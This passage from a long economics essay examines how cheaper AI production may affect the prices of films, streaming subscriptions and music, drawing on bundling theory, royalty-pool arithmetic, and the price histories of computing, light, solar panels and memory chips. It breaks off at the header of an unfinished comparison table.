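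So far these films compete only weakly with studio films for cinema audiences. The Prof G Media reviewer found *Dreams of Violets* gripping in places, but noticed that the story was disjointed and the dialogue didn't match the characters' lips. The Asia Business Daily's *A Film Entirely Created by AI to Hit the Big Screen* judged another Korean feature, made by one director in just over two months with only voice actors, to be below the standard of commercial films. Even good films need a distributor, and The Ankler's *A $5M Film?* argues that AI studios lack the marketing, distribution and legal expertise to sell theirs. A $5 million film with the average major-studio marketing budget of 2007 would cost about $41 million to make and release, with marketing accounting for seven-eighths of the total.

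*Young Washington* is a stronger competitor, with well-known actors such as Ben Kingsley. The Standard's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* reports that the film made more than $40 million at the box office, twice its production budget. After cinemas took their share, the distributor would have received roughly enough to cover the production budget, but not the marketing. The film appears to have used AI to look more expensive than it was, and viewers paid ordinary ticket prices.

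Cheap AI video competes more directly for people's evenings at home. The Economist cites a calculation that people aged 13 to 54 in eight large markets spend more time on YouTube than on everything from Disney, Fox, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery combined. 404 Media reports that the electronics company TCL shows its AI-generated films on a free channel with targeted advertising. Whether viewers will keep watching AI video is unclear. Sarandos said that a large Chinese microdrama company lost 70 percent of its audience engagement when it switched entirely to AI, but he did not name the company, and Netflix competes with microdramas. Most new Chinese microdramas now use AI, so other producers evidently expect an audience.

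### What would leave savings unspent

Studios would stop spending their savings on quality if viewers stopped rewarding it. In the contest model, if 1 percent more spending raised a studio's relative revenue by 0.5 percent instead of 1.25 percent, the best budget for each of the four studios would fall from $234 million to $94 million, even with no drop in production costs. This could happen if AI made every film look so good that viewers no longer noticed improvements, or if viewers came to care more about stories than spectacle. The fall in the biggest films' budgets since 2022 might be an early sign, but pressure from investors explains it at least as well.

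The four studios would then keep $156 million each, and profits that large would attract newcomers. Viewers would pay less only if the newcomers offered close substitutes and could charge less for them, which uniform ticket prices make difficult.

Owners of scarce names would lose their share if audiences accepted unknown or generated performers. In the example with the famous character, the rights are worth nothing once a film with an unknown character earns as much. Stars could gain, however, by licensing their digital likenesses. According to The Economist, the talent agency Creative Artists Agency says its stars have become interested in AI, provided they keep control and get paid. A star who no longer has to be on set could appear in ten films a year instead of two. The fee for each film might fall, but by Rosen's reasoning the star's total income could still rise, because the extra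 roles would largely be ones that less famous actors would otherwise have played.

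## Why subscription prices can rise as catalogues grow

A streaming service sells thousands of works for one monthly price. When films become cheaper to make, the service can add more, and households may be willing to pay more for the larger catalogue. Cheaper production can therefore lead to a higher subscription price, at least until households have no time to watch more.

### Two works for one price

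In *Bundling Information Goods* (1999), Bakos and Brynjolfsson study a seller whose works cost nothing to copy. Suppose the seller has two films, and each potential buyer values each film at between nothing and $1, with every value equally likely. How much someone values one film is unrelated to how much they value the other. If the seller offers the films separately, the best price for each is 50 cents. Half of the potential buyers buy each film, so the two films together bring in 50 cents per potential buyer.

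Now suppose the seller offers only the pair, at a price p. Viewers refuse if their two values add up to less than p. On a square with one film's value along each side, these viewers fill a triangle in one corner, with an area of p²/2 when p is at most $1. Revenue per potential buyer is therefore

p × (1 − p²/2).

Revenue per viewer is highest when p = √(2/3), or about 82 cents. At that price, two thirds of viewers buy the pair, and revenue is about 54 cents per viewer, 9 percent more than from separate sales.

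Selling the two films together earns more because high values for one film partly offset low values for the other. A viewer who values one film at 70 cents and the other at 20 would buy only the first if each were priced at 50 cents, but would pay 82 cents for both.

### Many works for one price

The total value of a bundle becomes easier to predict as the number of works grows. The average value grows in proportion to the number of works, but the spread around it (one standard deviation) grows only with the square root of that number. The spread is 58 percent of the average value for one film but only 6 percent for 100 films, so the seller of 100 films can charge a price close to the average and still keep almost everyone. The table applies the same assumptions to larger bundles, using a normal curve as an approximation for 20 and 100 works.

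| Works in the bundle | Best price | Viewers who buy | Revenue per potential buyer | Revenue from separate sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.82 | 67% | $0.54 | $0.50 |
| 20 | $8.17 | 92% | $7.53 | $5.00 |
| 100 | $44.46 | 97% | $43.24 | $25.00 |

As with the novel, cheaper production doesn't change the most profitable price for a given bundle. But if cheaper production lets the seller offer 100 works instead of 20, the most profitable price rises more than fivefold.

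Viewers get more works for that price, but they keep less of the value. Their average surplus from 100 works is $5.57 if they buy the bundle and $12.50 if they buy separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson write that any bundle of more than two such works leaves buyers worse off, but by the same arithmetic buyers gain slightly from bundles of three or four.

Bundling depends on cheap copies, because the seller supplies every subscriber with every work, including works the subscriber doesn't want. If subscribers value each work at between nothing and $1, large bundles stop being worthwhile once each copy costs the seller more than about 41 cents. This helps explain why cable companies sold films in bundles while shops sold video cassettes one at a time.

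### When viewers run out of time

The bundle price in the table grows without limit because each new film is worth as much as the last. Bakos and Brynjolfsson also consider viewers with a limited budget of time or money. In that version, each new work uses up the same fraction of the value that the earlier ones have left. If a full month of viewing is worth $30 to a household and each work takes 2 percent of what remains, n works are worth

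$30 × (1 − 0.98^n).

The first 100 works are worth $26.02 a month to this household. Another 100 add $3.45, and the next 200 add 52 cents. The service can't charge the household more than $30 a month, however many works it offers.

Cheap production can keep a catalogue growing long after subscribers have stopped noticing the additions. The 201st work adds about one cent a month to what an average household would pay. For a service with 10 million subscribers, that is worth at most $106,000 a month. At that rate, a $10 million film would take years to recover its cost, but a $100,000 AI film would do so quickly. A service could add hundreds of such films without being able to raise its price by a dollar.

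Similar works add even less value. In Bakos and Brynjolfsson's example, a CD with four times as many songs is worth only twice as much to the average listener. They also note that works some people dislike can cancel the benefits of bundling.

### American subscription prices since 2021

The combined American list price of nine streaming services rose 61 percent, from $95.91 a month in March 2021 to $154.41 in early September 2026 (Rashid N, *Streaming costs $702 a year more than in 2021*, 2026). Disney then raised the ad-free prices of Disney+ and Hulu by $2.50 each (CBS News, *Disney is raising prices for Disney+ and Hulu*, 2026), bringing the total to $159.41.

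| Service, without advertising | March 2021 | Late September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple TV | $4.99 | $14.99 | up 200% |
| Disney+ | $7.99 | $21.49 | up 169% |
| Paramount+ | $9.99 | $13.99 | up 40% |
| Peacock | $9.99 | $19.99 | up 100% |
| Spotify | $9.99 | $12.99 | up 30% |
| Hulu | $11.99 | $21.49 | up 79% |
| YouTube Premium | $11.99 | $15.99 | up 33% |
| Netflix | $13.99 | $19.99 | up 43% |
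| HBO Max | $14.99 | $18.49 | up 23% |
| All nine | $95.91 | $159.41 | up 66% |

Rashid N is a pen name, but the companies' announcements confirm the figures for several services. Netflix's website showed a rise of $1.50 to $15.49 in January 2022 (Shaw, 2022, *Netflix hikes monthly subscription prices as much as $2*), so the starting price of $13.99 is right. TheWrap (2026) took the current Netflix price from the same website. Peacock's notice to subscribers, quoted in Rusak's *Every Streaming Cost Increase In 2026*, gives $19.99.

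*Cutting the cord was supposed to save money* (Sataua, 2026) puts consumer price inflation at an average of 3.84 percent a year since 2019, or roughly a quarter over five and a half years. After adjusting for inflation, the basket of subscriptions costs about a third more. HBO Max's price has only kept pace with inflation, and Spotify's has risen slightly faster.

Official data show a much steeper rise in 2025, but the figures are easy to misread. Scripps News' *Streaming costs surge at seven times inflation in 2025* (2026) reports a 19.5 percent increase for the year. *Federal data underscores meteoric rise of streaming subscription prices in 2025* reports that same increase for November to December alone, which fits the 29 percent annual increase cited in the first section. The category also includes video rental and video games, so neither figure measures streaming subscriptions alone.

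List prices can also overstate what households pay, because services sell bundles. Disney+ and Hulu without advertising now cost $21.49 each but $21.99 together, so a household that already pays for one can add the other for 50 cents. In March 2021 the two cost $19.98 when bought separately. A household that wants both now pays only 10 percent more, which is a fall in real terms, while one that wants only Disney+ pays almost three times what it did then.

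### Cheaper plans with advertising

Most services now also sell a cheaper plan with advertising. Sataua added up the prices of eight video services in early September 2026 and got $139.41 a month without advertising, or $89.92 with the standard advertising plan where one existed. The lower total is about what a similar set cost without advertising four years earlier. Netflix with advertising costs $8.99, less than its ad-free plan did in 2021, but subscribers also have to watch adverts.

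Bakos and Brynjolfsson's theory helps explain these plans. Bundling evens out differences in taste from film to film, but not the difference between people who watch a lot and people who watch little. Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that a seller can profit from offering a deliberately worse version to buyers who value the whole bundle less.

Suppose 40 households watch a lot and would pay $24 for an ad-free plan or $14 for a plan with adverts. Another 60 watch little and would pay $12 for the ad-free plan or $10 for the one with adverts. If the service offers only the ad-free plan, the best price is $12, which brings in $1,200. Adding the plan with adverts at $10 lets the service raise the ad-free price to $20. The heavy viewers still have no reason to switch to the cheaper plan, and subscription revenue rises to $1,400, before counting any money from advertisers.

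S&P Global found that the average US price of the cheapest plan at nine services was flat from 2020 to 2023, then rose to $10.77 by the end of March 2026. Ad-free prices rose faster because services that also offered a cheaper plan could raise them with less risk of losing customers altogether.

### Why prices rose

The companies say that subscribers are getting more. Netflix explained its 2026 price increase by saying "we deliver more value to our members", according to The Shortcut's *Netflix price increase* (2026). This fits the bundling theory, but a company would probably say this whatever its reason for raising prices.

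Some catalogues may have become less attractive while prices rose. Sataua cites a fall in the number of original scripted series in the United States, from about 600 in 2022 to 516 in 2023. The count covers only new series, and older shows can stay in a catalogue for years. Still, the fall makes it unlikely that growing catalogues explain the price increases since then.

The end of introductory prices explains the differences between services better. Apple TV and Disney+, the two cheapest video services in 2021, have had the largest percentage increases, and HBO Max, the most expensive, has had the smallest. In 2021 the most expensive of the seven video services in the table cost three times as much as the cheapest, and now it costs about one and a half times as much. Apple TV also started with few shows and has added many since 2019, so part of its increase may reflect a better catalogue.

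A low price made sense while each new subscriber might stay for years. But by 2023 Netflix had 77 million subscribers in the United States and Canada and was struggling to find more, according to Fortune (2023), and older media companies needed to replace revenue from their shrinking television businesses. Fortune (2022) reported that Paramount was on course to lose $1.8 billion on streaming that year. Losses gave the companies a reason to stop holding prices down to attract new subscribers, although losses alone don't allow a company to charge more, because subscribers can leave.

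How much a company can charge depends on its market power. When Netflix raised the price of its standard plan from $17.99 to $19.99 in March 2026, it would have lost revenue only if more than 10 percent of subscribers on that plan had left. In May, Netflix lost 2 percent of its subscribers, the same monthly rate as over the previous year, according to figures from the research firm Antenna reported by Sataua. There was no sign of a mass departure, though some subscribers may have moved to the plan with advertising and others had perhaps not yet paid the new price. Peacock lost subscribers at a monthly rate of 7 percent.

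A large catalogue can give a company market power. In *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1999), Bakos and Brynjolfsson find that a company with a large bundle can drive a seller of a single product out of business. A household that already has more to watch than it has time for will pay little for one more show from a small rival. Netflix raised its prices without a merger, after its planned purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery had fallen through, according to Cloudwards' *Netflix Raises Prices. Again* (2026).

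Sports rights are harder to judge. In *Why prices keep going up for streaming services*, Los Angeles Times reporters Lee and Battaglio name higher programming costs as a cause, and Quartz (2026) reports that Netflix has put money into live sport. But the fee for a season of matches is usually fixed, like a first-copy cost, so buying the rights raises the most profitable price only if the matches make subscribers willing to pay more. Bakos and Brynjolfsson suggest that cable companies sold big boxing matches separately because a few viewers would pay a great deal for them and most would pay nothing.

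### AI music and its listeners

Music is a better test of cheap production than film, because AI can already make complete songs that listeners accept. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that in a 2025 blind test for the French streaming service Deezer, 97 percent of people given two AI songs and one human song could not pick out the AI songs.

Deezer received 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026 and 75,000 a day in April, when they made up 44 percent of new tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of new tracks on the busiest days.

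People listen to very little AI music. Wendel reports that AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of all streams on Deezer, and that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI music is less than half a percent of all streams. AI ebooks, by contrast, accounted for about an eighth of the use of new titles. This comparison understates AI music's popularity a little, because Deezer's streams include decades of older songs.

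Deezer also holds the figure down by excluding the AI tracks it detects from recommendations, so listeners come across them less often. Still, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one AI track in their playlists, according to Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026). One track is a low threshold, but 74 percent of streaming users in the survey thought they had none.

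Some listeners would pay nothing for more AI music, or would pay to avoid it. In the same survey, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter it out, and Deezer plans to offer a search filter for it by the end of 2026. Adding millions of AI tracks does not make a catalogue worth more to these subscribers. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also describes research by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November.

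### How a shared royalty pool works

Most music services pay for songs out of a shared pool, as AI Productivity's *Deezer* (2026) describes. The service sets aside part of its revenue and divides it in proportion to streams:

payment for a track = pool × streams of the track / all streams.

Suppose a streaming service has a million subscribers, who each pay $12 and play 800 songs a month. If the service puts $8 million a month into the royalty pool, each stream earns one cent, and a singer with 100,000 streams earns $1,000. How AI tracks affect the singer's earnings depends on who plays them.

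| What happens | All streams | Payment per stream | Singer's streams | Singer's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | 800 million | 1 cent | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| New AI tracks that nobody plays | 800 million | 1 cent | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| Listeners move 3% of their plays to AI tracks | 800 million | 1 cent | 97,000 | $970 |
| Bots add plays until AI has 3% of streams | 825 million | 0.97 cents | 100,000 | $970 |

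If the number of tracks doubles, the average payment per track halves, but this alone doesn't cost the singer anything. The singer loses money when their share of streams falls, and the loss is the same whether AI tracks take real listeners or bots add false plays. If the service detects the bots and leaves their streams out, as Deezer says it does, the singer gets the $1,000 again.

The pool makes fraud attractive because one account can collect money that other subscribers paid. In this example, someone who buys a $12 subscription and has a bot play their own tracks 20,000 times a month would earn nearly $200 from the pool. If the service instead divided each subscriber's $8 among the artists that subscriber played, the same scheme could earn no more than $8. Cheap AI tracks probably help fraudsters, who can spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single song gets a suspicious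 number.

Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, reports that Deezer will delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months. Deleting unplayed tracks saves storage and makes searching easier, but it does not change anyone's royalties.

Wendel also cites a forecast made for CISAC, an organisation of royalty-collecting societies, that nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. For AI tracks to take that much from a pool like this one, their share of paid streams would have to rise from at most 3 percent on Deezer now to about 25 percent. CISAC represents the people who would lose the money, and the forecast may include losses outside streaming.

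Amazon's Kindle Unlimited uses a similar system for ebooks. Amazon sets the size of a monthly fund and divides it among authors by the number of pages subscribers read. If the fund is $50 million and subscribers read 12.5 billion pages, an author earns 0.4 cents a page, or $1.20 when someone finishes a 300-page novel. If AI books lead subscribers to read 12 percent more pages and Amazon leaves the fund unchanged, the same novel earns $1.07. Amazon could prevent that fall by adding $6 million to the fund, whereas a music service usually agrees on a share of revenue with record companies in advance. Payment by the page also limits what a bad AI book can earn, because its author gets only 4 cents from a reader who gives up after ten pages.

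None of this lowers the subscriber's price. In the music example, the service pays $8 of every $12 into the pool whether a song cost $50,000 to record or nothing to generate. The person who uploads an AI song keeps the whole saving, and the service has none to pass on. If the pool is always two thirds of revenue and the service has no other cost per subscriber, its most profitable price is the one that brings in the most revenue. AI tracks change that price only if they change what people will pay for the service.

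A new service that offered only AI music could put more pressure on prices. It would not need to pay the usual royalties, so it could charge $3 a month and still make a profit. If many listeners were happy with it, existing services might have to cut their prices or accept fewer subscribers. But on Deezer, where the subscription already includes AI music, listeners choose other songs at least 97 percent of the time.

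## How falling costs reached prices in computing, lighting and solar panels

Buyers of computing, lighting and solar panels have gained much more from cheaper production than subscribers to music services have. A calculation now costs trillions of times less than it did in 1850, and light costs thousands of times less than it did in the Middle Ages. But prices in these markets have not always followed costs. Memory chips, for example, became far more expensive in 2026.

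### The price of a calculation

Computers from 1966 and 2006 differ so much that their list prices are hard to compare. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, instead compared the cost of doing the same amount of calculation on 253 devices.

Nordhaus's baseline is a person with pencil and paper, who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He sets this person's speed at one computation per second, so a million computations take 278 hours. Around 1850, they cost about $458 at 2006 prices. Nordhaus rated early calculators by their speed of addition, the first electronic computers by formulas that combine speed with memory, and recent computers by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as compressing files or playing chess. In the cost of a computation, he included operating costs and a share of the machine's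 purchase price, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

By 2006, a million computations cost about six hundred-billionths of a dollar, a fall by a factor of about seven trillion. Progress was slow until the 1940s. The price then fell by about 31 percent a year until 1980 and 47 percent a year after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent.)

Nordhaus's index joins together different tests over 150 years, so errors could build up. He checked it with a simple experiment, in which an ordinary Dell computer performed 100 billion multiplications in a minute and a trillion additions in just over five minutes. That made it 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index. The two figures are close enough to make the overall result convincing, although it leaves out the cost of software.

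### More power for the same money

The price of a computer fell much less than the price of a calculation. Nordhaus reports the typical speed and cost per computation of each period's machines. Multiplying the two gives a rough cost for an hour's use of a typical machine.

| Period | Speed (person = 1) | Cost of a million computations (2006 dollars) | Cost of running the machine for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
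| 1960s | 2.9 million | $0.034 | $355 |
| 1980s | 150 million | $0.000047 | $26 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | $0.00000000014 | $0.41 |

Between the 1960s and the early 2000s, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of almost 250 million, but the hourly cost of a typical machine fell by a factor of only about 860. The rest of the gain came from machines becoming 290,000 times as fast. Part of the fall in hourly cost came from people buying small computers instead of room-sized ones.

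When someone spends $800 on a new computer every four years, the quality-adjusted price falls even though the amount paid stays the same. At the rate of progress since 1980, each machine does about 13 times as much calculation as the last.

Computers also contain much besides the processor, the chip that does most of the calculating. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809 and its Intel processor cost $218. The other $591 paid for the disk drive, software, case, assembly and so on. If the processor had been free, the computer would have been only 27 percent cheaper.

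### Two ways to measure chip prices

Statisticians track processor prices in two main ways. The matched-model method follows the price of the same model from one period to the next. The hedonic method adjusts prices for changes in speed and other features, as in the television example in the first section.

Suppose a processor costs $300, and a year later its maker launches one that is 40 percent faster at the same price. If the maker cuts the old model to $214, both methods show a fall of 29 percent. If the old model stays at $300, the matched-model method shows no change, even though a buyer of the new model pays 29 percent less for each unit of speed.

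Something like the second case happened at Intel, the dominant maker of processors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that every desktop processor Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a list-price cut within a year. The share fell to about 60 percent for processors introduced between 2004 and 2009, and to about 20 percent for later ones. Between 2009 and 2013, the official American price index, which seems to rely on matched models, fell by only 6 percent a year, while the paper's hedonic index, based on benchmark performance, fell by 42 percent a year.

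Nobody outside Intel knows why the list prices stopped falling. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Intel may have wanted more revenue from older models, or may have given large customers discounts that didn't appear on the price list. They therefore prefer an index based on prices early in a model's life.

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, argues that the slowdown was real. His hedonic price index, which accounts for chip features such as clock speed and built-in memory, fell by about 70 percent a year around 2000 but by only 3 percent a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. He also looked for the hidden discounts by comparing list prices with online shop prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010. If Intel had been quietly discounting older chips, their shop prices should have begun to fall relative to their list prices after 2006, but they didn't.

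That test ends at the start of 2011, before most of the period in which the two indexes disagree. It also uses shop prices, which might not reflect discounts to large computer makers.

Much of the disagreement is about which features to measure. Clock speed stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips overheated, so Intel put several processing cores on each chip instead. Programs that can divide their work between cores benefit much more from this than others do. Flamm found that after 2005, Intel's desktop processors improved by 17 to 25 percent a year on single tasks. Byrne and colleagues put the improvement at 29 percent a year when processors handle many tasks at once.

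A rough calculation suggests that prices fell much faster than the 3 percent a year in one index, but at a rate well below the 42 percent in the other. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average list price of newly introduced chips, unadjusted for quality, fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. If performance rose by 17 percent a year, the price of a given level of performance fell by about 24 percent a year. If performance rose by 29 percent a year, that price fell by 31 percent.

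How much of Intel's savings seem to have reached buyers depends on the price index used. Intel's investor presentations imply that its manufacturing cost per transistor, the basic component of a chip, fell by 13 to 18 percent a year between 2010 and 2012. Intel kept most of the saving if prices fell by 3 percent a year, but buyers gained more than the fall in transistor costs if prices fell by 42 percent. The larger fall is possible if better designs got more performance out of each transistor. Flamm notes that Intel began a determined effort to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its main rival, AMD, had become a much weaker competitor.

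Memory chips provide clearer evidence of a slowdown because Intel's price lists don't affect them. Korean export prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers, fell by about 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year over the next five years.

### When mark-ups change

Prices can also speed up or slow down because sellers' mark-ups change. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, separated the two causes using the accounts of Intel and of Micron, an American maker of DRAM. They measured the mark-up as the ratio of price to average cost, which gives

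price per transistor = average cost per transistor × mark-up ratio.

Between 1990 and 1995, Micron's cost per transistor fell by nearly 25 percent a year, but its price per transistor fell by only about 13.5 percent a year. The ratio of price to cost must therefore have grown by about 15 percent a year. If a chip cost $10 to make and sold for $12, a year at those rates would have lowered its cost to $7.50 and its price to $10.38.

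From 1995 to 2001, the mark-up shrank again while costs fell almost twice as fast as before. Quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by nearly 54 percent a year, compared with 15 percent a year in the earlier period. Anyone who looked only at prices would have overestimated how much technical progress had sped up. After 2001 the mark-up recovered and prices fell more slowly.

The mark-up on DRAM depends heavily on how much production capacity the industry has. In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies sold so much DRAM that prices collapsed, and Intel and most other American makers stopped producing it. Many new factories also opened before the price collapse of the late 1990s. The split between costs and mark-ups is not exact, because weak demand also raises average cost. Manufacturers still have to pay for their equipment when their factories are half empty.

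Intel's mark-up was steadier. Quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 30 percent a year from 1988 to 1994, 63 percent from 1994 to 2001 and about 40 percent from 2001 to 2004. Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown in the last period to a rising mark-up, but slower cost reductions become the main cause if that period starts in 2000 instead of 2001.

It is therefore risky to judge pass-through from a few years of prices. If a mark-up rises and later falls back to its old level, buyers get the saving, but they may wait years for it.

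### The price of light

Before measuring the price of a calculation, Nordhaus had done something similar for light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes his experiments with wood fires, oil lamps and a light meter. A candle gives off 13 lumens, the standard unit of brightness, so it produces 13 lumen-hours in an hour. Gathering and chopping wood for 60 hours would fuel a fire that gives 1,000 lumen-hours in total. A modern bulb is almost 100 times as bright as a candle, so it produces 1,000 lumen-hours in less than an hour.

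Measuring the price of light in hours of work avoids comparing money across centuries. It also combines two causes of progress, because an hour of light can take less work when lighting improves or when wages rise.

Economic historians have estimated the price of light in Britain in money terms. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, a million lumen-hours cost around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both at 2000 prices, a fall by a factor of about 16,000. The estimates combine the price of fuel or electricity, the cost of the lamp and the amount of light produced from each unit of energy.

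Light has become cheaper since 1700 mostly because the same energy now produces more of it. A kilowatt-hour produced about 30 lumen-hours in 1700 and 25,000 by 2000. Better candles contributed little to this gain, since their output per unit of energy less than tripled in two centuries. Switching from candles to gas and then to electricity contributed far more.

Electricity companies charge for electricity rather than light, so they can't easily keep the saving from a more efficient bulb. A household that needs half as much power for the same brightness pays half as much. The bulb's maker could try to collect the saving by charging more for the bulb, but only until rivals offered equally good ones.

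People used the saving mostly to buy more light. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimate that by 2000 light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, while each person used 6,500 times as much. Average spending on light per person was therefore at most about 2.2 times its 1800 level, although income per person was 15 times as high. If we attribute all of the increase in use to the lower price, the elasticity of demand was about 1.1. If use would have risen in line with income anyway, the elasticity was closer to 0.8.

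### Solar panels and the silicon shortage

From 1979 to 2010, the price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent each time the total number ever produced doubled, according to *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* (Reichelstein and Sahoo, 2015). But the price stopped falling for several years in the 2000s because one material became scarce.

Most solar panels contain very pure silicon. Its makers had mainly supplied the chip industry until Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies in 2004, and they were slow to expand production. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reports that the price of a kilogram rose from $25 in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, which stopped the fall in panel prices. MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) gives a price of $400 for 2007, but this was for immediate delivery, and panel makers mostly bought on contract for less.

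Suppose a solar panel costs $3.30 per watt it can produce, with 30 cents going to silicon and $3 to everything else. Better manufacturing then cuts the other costs to $2.20, but the cost of silicon rises to $1.10. The total is still $3.30, and silicon now makes up a third of it, which is about the largest share that MIT Technology Review reports.

Panel makers don't seem to have profited much from the shortage. In the accounts of 15 manufacturers collected by Pillai (2015) in *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*, gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, stayed between 17 and 22 percent from 2005 to 2010. The extra money went to silicon suppliers. Similarly, the owner of a famous film character can collect a studio's savings when the character becomes relatively scarce.

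Unlike a film character, silicon can be manufactured in larger quantities, and the shortage ended in 2009 after new factories opened. Pillai finds that cheaper silicon was one of the main reasons panel costs fell between 2005 and 2012, along with better technology, the growth of low-cost Chinese producers and greater investment across the industry. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* has since put the price of Chinese silicon at about $6 a kilogram, well below its level before the shortage.

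Panel makers then built too much capacity, and prices fell further than costs. Prices dropped by 40 percent in 2011. Reichelstein and Sahoo estimate that at the end of 2012 a manufacturer needed $1.19 a watt to cover all its costs, including factories, but the market price was about 80 cents. The manufacturers Pillai studied had an average gross margin of only 2 percent that year. They kept producing because 80 cents still covered materials, wages and other costs they could avoid by stopping, and stopping would not recover what they had spent on factories.

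Buyers in 2012 therefore gained more than the companies saved in costs, at the expense of the companies' shareholders. Nobody would build another factory at those prices, so they couldn't last, and they recovered somewhat in late 2013. But costs were still falling quickly. Reichelstein and Sahoo estimate that manufacturing costs other than equipment fell by 26 percent with each doubling of total production, faster than the long-run trend in prices.

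### Memory and graphics chips in 2026

Memory chips are now also in short supply, mainly because of AI data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. DRAM and flash memory, which stores data permanently, are expected to account for 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. On those figures, the companies would spend more than twice as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and about 9 percent less on everything else.

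Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third, with a further rise of about 20 percent forecast for the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases would make DRAM about three times as expensive as in the first quarter.

The average buyer has probably faced a smaller increase. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that industry DRAM revenue rose by 24.5 percent in the third quarter, to more than $192.6 billion, so the average price can't have risen by 40 percent unless makers shipped less memory than in the second quarter. One reason for the difference is that nearly half of purchases are made under long-term contracts that cap the price.

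A price can nearly triple without any rise in production costs if makers can't expand quickly. Suppose buyers want 50 percent more memory chips at every price, makers can supply only 10 percent more, and demand has a constant elasticity of 0.3. The price must then rise to 2.8 times its old level to bring demand down to what makers can supply. If each chip also became cheaper to make, the makers would keep the saving.

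Customers with no connection to AI also pay more, because the same factories can serve either market. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that phone makers are producing fewer phones, yet the price of phone memory is still rising because suppliers are moving capacity to more profitable server memory.

The memory used with graphics chips has also become more expensive. Demand for the newest type, GDDR7, comes mainly from AI chips, and its output is limited because manufacturers are using advanced production lines for server memory. Some computer brands are reconsidering the older GDDR6 to save money, but suppliers are phasing it out. Graphics cards need one of these types of memory, so their makers face higher costs even if the graphics processor becomes cheaper to produce.

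Forecasters disagree about supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers' supplies to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. Yicai reports that makers are adding capacity and shipments are growing. Both expect the shortage to continue for now.

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that price rises will slow from 10–15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 to 0–5 percent in each of the last two quarters of 2027. The forecasts for 2027 still add up to a rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year. New factories eventually ended the silicon shortage and could do the same for memory, but none of these forecasts has prices falling again before 2028.

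### Why buyers got the savings

Competition helped buyers in all these markets, even when there were few sellers. By 2011, three companies made 80 to 90 percent of DRAM sales, yet prices had been falling by more than a third a year for several years. Their chips were close substitutes, so a company that kept its prices high would have lost customers quickly. Intel had more freedom to set prices because AMD was its only important rival in processors.

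Comparable units make this kind of competition possible. Buyers can compare solar panels by price per watt and memory chips by price per gigabit, so they notice if one seller asks 20 percent more for the same quantity. Novels are differentiated goods and have no such unit.

Much of the saving was also on the cost of each unit, such as the silicon in a panel or the energy for an hour of light. Chips increasingly have large first-copy costs, the costs of producing the first one. According to Flamm, a set of masks, the stencils used to print a chip design onto silicon, cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million for the technology Intel introduced in 2014. Over roughly the same period, the cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million to about $270 million. A $270 million design adds 90 cents to the cost of each processor if 300 million are made, but $270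 if only a million are made.

Almost all the cost of packaged software, such as a word processor, is in producing the first copy. Flamm cites studies in which its quality-adjusted price fell by 6 to 20 percent a year, much more slowly than processor prices in the years when those fell fastest. Software is closer to a novel or a film than a memory chip is, so this is a reason for caution about expecting the prices of creative goods to fall as fast as chip prices did. However, the cost of writing software also fell more slowly than the cost of making chips, so the difference doesn't only reflect how much of the savings reached prices.

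Buyers also bought far more computing and light as prices fell. Lower costs can reduce prices even if sales don't grow, but growing sales spread design costs over more units and gave companies a reason to build larger factories and develop better technology. Without that growth, costs would probably have fallen much less. When demand grows faster than capacity, however, prices can rise, as they have for computer memory this year.

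Creative goods share some of these conditions.

| Good | Rival sellers | Comparable units | Saving from AI on each unit sold | Room for buyers to use much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
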